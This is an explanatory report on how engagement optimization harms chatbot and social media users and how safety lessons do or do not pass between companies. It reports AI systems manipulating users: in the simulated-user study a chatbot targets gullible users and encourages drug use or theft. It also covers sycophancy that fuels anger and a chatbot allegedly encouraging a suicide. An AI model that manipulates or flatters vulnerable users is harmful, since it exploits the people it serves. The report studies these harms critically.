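# How safety lessons pass, or fail to pass, between companion apps, social media firms and frontier AI labs

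## What counts as a safety lesson, and how can one pass between companies?

A safety lesson is a finding about how a product harms its users, or about what prevents the harm, stated clearly enough for someone else to act on it. An example is "Our chatbot began to encourage drug use after we trained it on users' thumbs-up votes, mostly when talking to users who depended on it", because another company could check its own training for the same problem. "Chatbots are bad for lonely people" is too vague to count, because nobody could use it to change a product.

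Companion app makers, social media firms and frontier AI labs have all had reason to collect such lessons. Their products differ, but they all do better commercially when people keep coming back, and some failure modes (recognisable ways a product goes wrong) have appeared in more than one of these industries. Scholars call it vicarious learning when one organisation learns from what happened to another. The rest of this report examines how often that happens among these companies and what hinders it.

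### What the companies sell and what they count

Companion apps such as Replika, Chai and Character.AI mainly offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or character. They usually have a free tier and a paid subscription. Character.AI's subscription costs $9.99 a month, according to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer for the advertising trade. Rijo cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe, which pushes the apps towards advertising.

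Computing alone can cost a companion app more than it earns. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reported that Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026 while taking in a little over $5.3 million a month. At that rate, its revenue over the eight months was roughly $42 million. A free user who chats for hours therefore costs the company money, unless that user eventually subscribes or advertising covers the expense.

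*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a 2023 paper by Irvine, Boubert and other Chai researchers, gives an unusually frank account of what such an app measures. It defines four measures: the average number of messages a user sends per conversation, the share of replies that users ask the chatbot to redo, the share that earn a high star rating, and retention. Retention is the share of users who come back a set time after their first conversation, typically on the thirtieth day. Companies most often want to raise retention, but it takes a month to measure, so conversation length serves as a quicker stand-in.

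Social media firms sell advertisers access to people's attention. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned about 98% of its revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2025 ($50.08 billion of $51.24 billion), according to figures in PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025). In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported the number of ads it had shown and 3.60 billion "daily active people", meaning people who visit at least one of its main apps on a given day.

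Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI sells subscriptions to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and has more recently moved into shopping and advertising. It describes this business in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, where it also celebrates record numbers of daily and weekly users. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they get done what they came for. It said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful.

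Those return visits are retention, the same quantity that Chai set out to raise. OpenAI reads it as a sign of usefulness and Chai as a sign of an absorbing conversation. Both readings are reasonable, and retention alone doesn't show which is right. It also doesn't show whether people return because the chatbot helped or because they have nobody else to talk to.

The border between a companion app and a general assistant is blurry. California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, which includes giving human-like responses, meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts customer service bots and systems that companies market for efficiency or technical assistance, Rijo notes. But a general assistant with a memory does much of what the definition describes when someone talks to it every evening.

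### How a chatbot changes after its first training

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which makes it fluent but not good at conversation. Most of a chatbot's manner comes from the steps its makers take next, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT.

The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. There are far too many answers for people to score them all, so developers collect a limited set of human ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings and do the scoring. A developer usually combines several scores, for correctness, safety and how much users like the answer, and the weight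 each one gets shapes the chatbot's character.

The ratings can come from paid contractors, from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or from users' behaviour alone. Chai used behaviour. In the simplest version of its method, a reply counts as good if the user answered it and bad if the user stopped there. Chai's reward model, trained on this data, estimates the probability that a reply will keep the conversation going. The chatbot drafts several replies, and the user sees the one that scores highest.

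Before releasing a new model, OpenAI runs it through sets of test questions, checks it for dangerous behaviour and has experienced staff chat with it. Then it runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new model to a small number of randomly chosen users and compares their ratings and patterns of use with those of users who still have the old one. If the results look good, everyone gets the new model.

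### What can go wrong

Engagement optimization means changing a product or model so that people use it longer, more often or more intensely. Chai's way of picking replies is a pure example. The term doesn't imply harm, since people also spend more time with a language tutor when it gets better at teaching.

A feedback loop forms when users' reactions shape the model and the changed model shapes their next reactions. Suppose a chatbot's users reward jokes. It jokes more, users who wanted serious answers leave, and the next ratings come from people who like jokes even more. Irvine and colleagues listed a cycle of this kind as an aim for future work, in which they would alternately retrain the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

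Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when this is misleading or against the user's interests. For example, a chatbot might call an obviously flawed business plan brilliant. OpenAI also applied the term to more serious behavior, such as "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions", when it wrote about a ChatGPT update that it had to withdraw in 2025.

Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it harms the user's wellbeing or other relationships, as when someone stops ringing friends because the chatbot is easier company. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, show signs of heightened attachment. It warned that such rare cases are hard to detect and that its estimates may change a lot as its methods improve.

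A vulnerable user is someone more likely than most to be harmed by a product, for example because of age, isolation or mental illness. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why such users need separate attention. The researchers took a small chatbot that had already had safety training and trained it further, over several rounds, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked to it as they might to a therapist, about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most gave a thumbs-up to sound advice, but a small group, as few as 2%, gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The background text about this group hinted that they were gullible or over-dependent. The model learned to detect these hints and encouraged those users, while still giving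 everyone else sound advice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the manipulative models. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often this happens in real products. It does show that a company's average scores could improve while its product got worse for one user in fifty.

Some evidence from real people links heavy use to poor wellbeing. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The cause may run the other way, since unhappy people may use chatbots more. Either way, a company that looks only at usage will count heavy use by some of its worst-off users as a success.

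### Five steps, and how a lesson gets lost

For a safety lesson to pass from one company to another, someone has to notice the harm, record it and share what they learned. Another company then has to believe the lesson applies and keep acting on it.

Lantern, an invented companion app, runs an A/B test in which the character asks users to stay a little longer when they say good night. Conversations get longer and almost nobody complains, but some users who live alone now talk until four in the morning and miss work. The lesson would be that a character shouldn't plead with people who are trying to leave, because isolated users stay, and that a plain goodbye solves the problem.

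Even noticing the problem is hard, because the A/B test compares averages and the sleepless users move the average in the direction the team hoped for. Lantern finds out only because a support worker reads three similar emails in one week. If an automated system answered those emails instead, Lantern would not find out.

She tells the product manager, who switches the plea off. The only record is the line "removed farewell prompt" in the software's change log, and only two people know why it was removed. A postmortem (a written account of what happened, why, and what will change) would take an afternoon nobody can spare, and a lawyer might point out that a plaintiff could demand a copy.

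Suppose they write it anyway. Sharing it would mean telling customers, regulators and rivals that the app kept lonely people up at night, and Lantern gains nothing when a competitor avoids the same mistake. So the document stays on an internal drive, and if Lantern goes bankrupt, quite possibly no one will ever open it again.

Then the support worker changes jobs and tells the story at a conference, where a manager from a frontier lab hears it. The manager's product is a general assistant with no characters in it, so she assumes the story applies only to companion apps and thinks no more about it. She may be wrong about how people use her product. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 postmortem that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it "didn't see as much even a year ago".

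In the best case, the lab believes the story and bans pleading farewells. Eighteen months later retention dips, and a new team that has never heard of Lantern tests "warmer goodbyes" and finds that they raise retention. A sentence in a policy document won't stop the team from adopting them, but a safety test that every new model has to pass before release might, provided that someone keeps it up to date and has the authority to delay a launch. OpenAI took a step in this direction in October 2025, when it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. It had researched the subject earlier, but by its own account that work was not yet part of how it decided on releases.

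If each of the five steps succeeded seven times in ten, independently of the others, about one lesson in six would get through all five. The figure of seven in ten is made up, but the arithmetic shows how an industry of fairly competent people could still repeat its mistakes.

Two companies may have the same safeguard because each learned from its own mistakes. Showing that one learned from the other requires evidence, such as a citation, a person who worked at both, or a document that passed between them.

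### Know-how and knowledge of harm

Knowledge of how to raise engagement passes between companies much more easily than safety lessons do. Chai's first tests tracked users for about twelve hours and measured the percentage change in conversation length. Any rival could repeat the procedure and stood to make money if it worked.

Knowledge of harm has none of these advantages. The harm may take months to develop, and much of it happens away from the screen, in lost sleep or neglected friendships. Even experts disagree when they assess it. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A company that acts on a finding of harm also usually loses usage or has to delay a launch. None of the four measures in Chai's paper shows whether a user is better or worse off.

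The separation isn't perfect, though. Williams and colleagues cite the Chai paper as evidence that companies already train on user feedback, the practice their experiment tests. So a published method for increasing engagement helped outsiders study its dangers. Conversely, a less scrupulous company could learn from Lantern's postmortem which users will stay if the character begs.

Safety knowledge can also be either written or tacit. Written knowledge is in papers, postmortems, test sets and code. Tacit knowledge is what people know but haven't written down, often because they can't. OpenAI's staff testers do what the company calls "vibe checks", long informal conversations with a new model, and before the 2025 update some of them felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They had no number to set against its good test scores, and OpenAI released it. Interconnects, a newsletter on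 AI research, sympathised with the company, writing that odd models are common, that it is hard to say exactly what is odd about them, and that relying on a feeling seems risky.

Written knowledge can reach thousands of readers, but it tends to lose the circumstances that made it convincing. Tacit knowledge keeps those circumstances, but it moves only with the people who have it.

### The routes and the main events

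A lesson can leave a company through publications, job moves, incident reports, lawsuits or leaks. The company decides what outsiders learn from its publications and from the incident reports it writes about itself. Job moves are the main route for tacit knowledge, although the new employer may have hired the person for unrelated work. Lawsuits can expose details that a company would not volunteer. Rijo recounts that a Texas court filing of December 2024 listed features that made Character.AI's bots seem human, including "um"s and pauses that imitated someone composing a reply. But a complaint presents one side's case, and the parties may settle before a court has tested it. Leaks reveal internal documents in the company's own words, but usually without the surrounding discussion.

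The main events, in order:

- January 2018: Facebook starts to favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands, as Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'* (2018) reports.
- September 2021: The Wall Street Journal begins to publish internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied.
- February 2023: Luka, the company behind Replika, removes erotic role-play from the app.
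- March 2023: Chai's researchers publish their method for making chatbots more engaging.
- August 2024: Google pays about $2.7 billion in a licensing deal with Character.AI and re-hires its founders.
- October 2024: The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Character.AI user who had died by suicide, sues the company.
- April 2025: OpenAI releases a sycophantic update to ChatGPT and withdraws it within days.
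- October 2025: California enacts its companion chatbot law, and two weeks later OpenAI announces its new tests for emotional reliance.
- January 2026: Character.AI settles several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, a history that Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, recounts.
- May 2026: Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist.
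- October 2026: Character.AI files for bankruptcy, blaming "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports.
- December 2026: An auction yields a bid of over $32 million for Character.AI's platform, subject to court approval, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

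## What did social media firms know about engagement, and did Meta apply it to its own chatbots?

Social media firms tuned their products for engagement on a huge scale long before companion apps became popular. Facebook's experience is the best documented, because Frances Haugen copied its internal research. Many of her documents concern a change Facebook made in January 2018 to the News Feed, the personalised stream of posts people see when they open the app.

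### What Facebook rewarded

Facebook called its new aim "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook after the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used Haugen's documents to describe a commercial motive as well. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

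The company gave each kind of interaction a number of points:

| What a user did | Points |
|---|---|
| Liked a post | 1 |
| Reacted with an emoji, reshared without adding text, or replied to an invitation | 5 |
| Wrote a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook multiplied the points for each interaction by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It then arranged the News Feed to bring about as much of this interaction as possible.

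Facebook chose the weights with some care. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, according to the television station KEYT. Respondents cared more about whom they were interacting with than about the type of interaction, and Facebook adjusted its formula accordingly. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reported that emoji reactions had counted for five times as much as a like since 2017. Facebook reasoned that someone who picked an emoji had felt more than someone who clicked "like", according to Nieman Lab (2021).

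A long comment could earn a Facebook post 30 points, whether it was a condolence or an insult. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment had earned 30 points, together they would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

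### What Facebook's researchers found, and what it changed

The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

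In 2019, one Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that it had shifted from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones because of the new algorithm. Politicians have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own tone, but the company's data supported the complaint. Its data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. An employee had warned earlier that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam and abuse, and a colleague had replied that it was possible, according to the extract from the Post's article in Machine Learning Times.

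The staff proposed several fixes, including giving less weight to "downstream MSI", a prediction of how many comments and shares a post would collect as it passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, this reduced the spread of false content about politics and health, and in the spring of 2020 Facebook made the change for those subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend it to others. Facebook had presented MSI as a way to improve well-being, but according to Stepanov's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension and would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

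Nearly a year and a half later, in August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. It also eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. This did not reduce engagement at all, according to a short blog post, *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*.

Facebook disputed the broader charge. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had an integrity team to deal with this.

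### What seven platforms could agree on

Facebook's rivals had run similar experiments, mostly in private. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusual attempt to pool the results. Eighteen people representing seven large platforms, three universities and one institute spent a day discussing 20 propositions about how to rank posts. Staff of LinkedIn and Pinterest helped write the paper. Many of the public sources it cites are leaked Facebook documents, and it credits leaks and greater openness by companies with making the exercise possible.

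Their first proposition is that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back, which explains why firms are so attached to engagement. When researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent over the next three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The chronological feed also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook, partly because the normal ranking included quality filters.

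Those filters matter for a later proposition, that retention often improves in the long run when a platform also ranks posts by quality. Facebook tested this by removing some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, and most other measures of their activity were also up, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

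Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A team relying on such a test would probably have kept the clickbait in both cases.

Cunningham and colleagues also recommend asking people directly. A platform asks a random sample of users a question about a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time, and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms were already doing this. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used such predictions to rank political posts and cut views of misinformation by 12%.

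Survey answers change with the wording of the question, and one platform's predicted answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual ones. Several participants said that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, but the authors knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested without a platform's help whether ranking by engagement gives users what they want to see. They recruited roughly 800 Twitter users and compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for each of them with the tweets they would have seen in chronological order. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones. When asked whether they wanted to see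 such tweets, users rated the algorithm's political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). The difference is small and comes from one platform, but if the algorithm served users' wishes, they should have rated its choices higher.

Another company could learn from this that what people click or answer differs from what they would choose on reflection, so a system that learns only from their reactions will move away from what they want. It could also learn that a short test can miss the long-run effect, or even get its direction wrong. To apply these lessons, it would survey a random sample of its users and keep a comparison group for many months before trusting a gain in engagement.

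All of this can apply to chatbots as well as feeds. Chai counted a chatbot's reply as good if the user answered it, much as Facebook gave 30 points for a comment, even though people also answer insults. Yet when the workshop's participants spent an hour on generative AI, they discussed it as a tool for judging posts and giving users more control. The paper contains no discussion of chatbots as products that could go wrong in the same way. Carroll did make that connection, and later co-wrote the study in which a chatbot learned to encourage gullible simulated users to take drugs.

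### What Meta knew about teenagers

Three American court cases in 2026 brought out much more about young users, and all of them went badly for Meta:

- In Los Angeles, a jury in March held Meta and Google responsible for a young woman's anxiety and depression, which she traced to compulsive use of social media in early childhood. It awarded her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta appealed in July, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).
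- In Santa Fe, a jury found in March that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times, and set a penalty of $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. He ordered safety measures and a further $567 million, Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones reported for Reuters, but refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land. Meta said it would appeal.
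- In Oakland, Meta settled with nearly all US states in August, a little over a week into a trial. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing, as Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.

The most detailed source on the internal research is Judge Biedscheid's ruling, the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). It carries more weight than a complaint because the judge heard both sides, though a higher court may still disagree with him. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report in which staff called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like". In May 2020, Meta's researchers summarised neuroscience and nearly 80 of its own studies in a presentation called "Teen Fundamentals". They wrote that approval and acceptance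 were "huge rewards for teens", and that a teenager's immature frontal cortex did little to limit the pull of novelty and reward. A chart in the presentation showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions and then to less time spent.

By August 2022 the researchers had measured the result. Over one week, 18.3% of teenage Instagram users behaved in ways associated with problematic use, and 7.4% used the app at hours that probably cut into their sleep. A presentation from June 2023 included the remark that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". The company was therefore relying particularly on engagement signals to rank posts for its youngest users, even though its own research had given it reason to distrust those signals.

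Arturo Béjar led Facebook's Protect and Care team from 2009 to 2015 and returned from 2019 to 2021 as a consultant on well-being at Instagram. In the New Mexico trial, he said that a product that is very good at connecting people with their interests will also be very good at connecting an adult with little girls, if that is the adult's interest. Meta's staff had found this in June 2019, when they looked at which accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who win a child's trust in order to abuse them. Of the recommended accounts, 26% belonged to teenagers.

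In Oakland, Béjar testified that Meta had focused on how often and how long people used its products even when this was bad for them. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) also reports that the company called safe experiences for teenagers "an absolute imperative" and that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record in court. Meta has added separate teenage accounts with stricter settings since 2021.

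The Oakland settlement goes further. Meta will limit under-18s to two hours a day and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the restrictions, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta will also hide like counts from them and let them choose a feed without personalised ranking.

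Meta had good evidence that such choices depend on the default. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal document from 2021 in which 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% left them hidden when they were hidden by default. An optional feed may therefore reach few teenagers. Giving parents the final say may not help the worst-off teenagers either. Meta sponsored a study of 1,000 teenagers which, according to the plaintiff's lawyers in Los Angeles, found that those with earlier trauma were the most prone to addiction and that parental controls did little once they were dependent (The Washington Times, 2026).

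Other companies may learn less from the settlement than its size suggests. An independent auditor will examine Meta's data and internal documents, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, who co-wrote the 2024 workshop paper, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. However, about $5 billion of the money is due only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments, which gives the states a strong reason to pursue them. Béjar told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, that the settlement "allows Meta to define harm" and doesn't deal with what the algorithm recommends during the two permitted hours.

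### How much harm does social media do?

Experiments have found that changes to these products affect users less than the verdicts might suggest. Even large changes to ranking have typically moved broad measures such as well-being and political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. To test the MSI change, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and compared those who had the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. It found no difference in general well-being, although Zuckerberg had presented well-being as the point of the change. When Instagram hid like counts, negative social comparison fell by 2% and general well-being did not change, so the part of the settlement that deals with like counts may do little for well-being.

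Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these results, warn against reading them as proof that platforms do no harm. An experiment that changes some users' feeds can't detect what happens when every newspaper and political party starts writing for the new algorithm. It also compares one version of Facebook with another, not with life without Facebook. And averages can hide larger effects on small groups. A 1% change across all users might be a 10% change for a tenth of them, and diet videos that are harmless to most people may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

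The evidence for large effects has weaknesses too. Biedscheid cited a 2023 survey in which New Mexico high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely than lighter users to have symptoms of depression. But depressed teenagers may spend more time on their phones. An expert for the state, Zachary Ward, tried to isolate the effect of social media by adjusting for other factors in the survey data and drawing on medical studies. He estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. His estimate depends on the quality of that adjustment, and a survey can't cover everything that makes a child unhappy. Biedscheid accepted that abuse, neglect and poor neighbourhoods also play a part and that other platforms share the responsibility, but he still found Meta's platforms to be a significant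 contributing cause.

The case that social media harms teenagers is stronger for particular harms, such as lost sleep or messages from predatory strangers, than for a general decline in happiness. This fits the platforms' own experience. One told the workshop that "a narrow scope works". It said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it hard to raise well-being in general. A chatbot company can learn from the findings on particular harms without first settling whether social media makes teenagers less happy overall.

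### What Meta allowed its chatbots to do

Secrecy and competition may keep companies from sharing safety lessons, but they should not have kept two teams at Meta from doing so. The company had years of research on how sensitive teenagers are to reward and approval, and it was building chatbots that could provide both at any hour.

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz, who had co-written the 2021 article on MSI, revealed Meta's internal rules for these chatbots in a Reuters article, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025). The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. It allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Horwitz reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved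 the rules, along with its chief ethicist.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. The document included a disclaimer that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". In a letter, Senator Edward J. Markey's office harshly criticized Meta for leaving the rules alone until a reporter asked about them. Markey had already written to Zuckerberg about the company's chatbots in September 2023.

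Nobody outside Meta knows whether the people who approved the rules had read "Teen Fundamentals" or similar research. They may not have known of it, or they may have thought it irrelevant to chatbots. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material differs from producing it oneself. Yet Meta's rules sorted individual chatbot replies into acceptable and unacceptable, much as a social network's rules sort its users' posts. If Meta's staff approached chatbots as they would users' posts, they would have asked whether a sentence was too explicit and paid less attention to what months of affectionate sentences might do to a lonely 14-year-old. This is a guess, but it would explain why so many reviewers approved the document.

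The case is also an imperfect test of the engagement lesson, because the rules set limits on what a chatbot could say, and a chatbot can flirt with a child without being trained to hold the child's attention. Meta did train some chatbot models for engagement, but the rules alone don't show that it repeated the mistake it had made with MSI. They do show that an obviously risky permission got into a document that several departments had to approve, even though Meta's researchers had described teenagers' vulnerability in detail.

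In January 2026 Meta announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version. The New Mexico trial began days later, and Biedscheid heard an expert on online child exploitation explain how adults and adolescents could draw Meta's chatbots into sexualised conversations. His August order included safeguards for the chatbots, but California's list of the main terms of the Oakland settlement doesn't mention them. According to PBS, the order protects only children in New Mexico and gives Meta no deadline.

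## How did methods for making chatbots more engaging spread?

Meta trained its chatbots to hold people's interest, and in March 2026 its researchers published a detailed account of the method. Chai had published a similar method three years earlier, adapted from one that OpenAI used to make its models more helpful. Companies learned some of these techniques from each other's published papers, though in some cases two companies may have had the same idea independently.

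### How Chai's method works

OpenAI's 2022 method, InstructGPT, relies on a reward model trained on people's rankings of answers. Irvine and colleagues kept the reward model but not the human rankers. They wrote that ranking is slow and expensive, and that contractors may struggle to judge how engaging a reply is. An app's users provide this information for free by staying or leaving.

Chai started with GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. Chai then labelled millions of past replies automatically. In each conversation, it marked the last few replies before the user left as bad and all earlier ones as good. Marking the last two worked better than marking only the last one, perhaps because people often lose interest a little before they leave. The reward model trained on these labels could be much smaller than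 the chatbot, about a fiftieth of its size.

The reward model normally chose from four drafts. Generating sixteen made conversations about another 14% longer, but it took four times as much computing, and each extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%. Training the reward model on ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times as large added only 5. An app with many users therefore had an advantage over its rivals, though Chai gave up some of this advantage by publishing its code and a dataset of 50 million partial conversations with their labels.

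A small improvement in each reply can make conversations much longer. In a simple model where every reply keeps the user talking with the same probability p, the expected length of a conversation is 1/(1 − p) turns. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.94, four more users in a hundred answer each reply, and the expected length grows from 10 turns to nearly 17. That is a 67% increase, close to Chai's best reported gain of 70%. Someone who compared the old and new replies one by one might hardly have noticed a difference.

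The paper's other headline figure, a rise of over 30% in retention, comes from a separate test. Chai gave new users one of three reward models, or none, and followed them for thirty days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
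| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that prolonged conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back, so conversation length was a poor measure of retention. Facebook and YouTube had learned something similar when clickbait raised activity for a few weeks and lowered it later. This is useful to a safety team because it suggests that a company can give up some very long conversations without losing its users.

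On one day in October 2022, half of the 531,044 conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500, and about one in a thousand had more than 5,000. If every reply had a 0.94 probability of keeping a user in the conversation, whoever the user was, a conversation of 500 turns would almost never happen, so a few people were evidently using the app very differently from everyone else.

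These extreme cases made the average unstable, so the researchers calculated it only from conversations of at most 100 messages. This was statistically sensible, but it meant that the main measure left out the people who talked to the chatbot most, and the paper contains no other analysis of how they were doing.

### A death in Belgium, and what Chai published next

In the month the paper appeared, the press reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Chai's app. According to the reports, the chatbot had encouraged him to sacrifice himself to stop climate change, and his widow believed he would still be alive if not for the chatbot.

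While writing up their experiment on user feedback, Williams and colleagues noticed that the chatbot's messages in the published screenshots looked like those of their own manipulative models. They suggested that Chai's training for engagement might have worked against the model's safety training. Testing this hypothesis would require Chai's records, which could show whether the reward model had selected those messages and what the alternatives were.

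Chai published two papers on safety over the next three months. In April, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) reported tests of chatbots with different amounts of moderation. Heavy-handed moderation seemed to make the experience worse, but a moderate amount could increase retention. The abstract doesn't mention the death. In June, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) described how Chai screened new characters. The company fed each one thousands of logged conversations, ran a safety classifier over the replies, and rejected characters that did badly.

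Both papers contain something another company could use. A finding that safety can help business is probably the easiest to pass on, since a rival gives up nothing by acting on it. But Lu and colleagues judged moderation by whether users enjoyed the app and came back, so their result doesn't support a safeguard that reduces retention. The screening can also miss a character that replies acceptably to other people's logged conversations but goes wrong over several weeks with one desperate person, whose messages depend on what it told him the day before.

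### Meta's fifteen versions

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards. It trained each new version partly on people's conversations with earlier ones, which is close to the feedback loop that Chai's researchers had named as a future goal.

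The paper lists Chai among the products that show demand for such characters, but it doesn't cite Chai's research. Meta may have known Chai's method or worked it out independently. The methods in Meta's paper may spread further, since three of its authors have already moved to OpenAI or xAI.

The main scorer was a preference model. Meta showed trained annotators two replies and asked which was more engaging. The model gives each reply a score, r, and uses the scores to estimate which reply an annotator would choose:

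P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This is the standard way to train a reward model, and labs use the same formula to make models more accurate or more harmless. Here the annotators' instructions made engagement the target.

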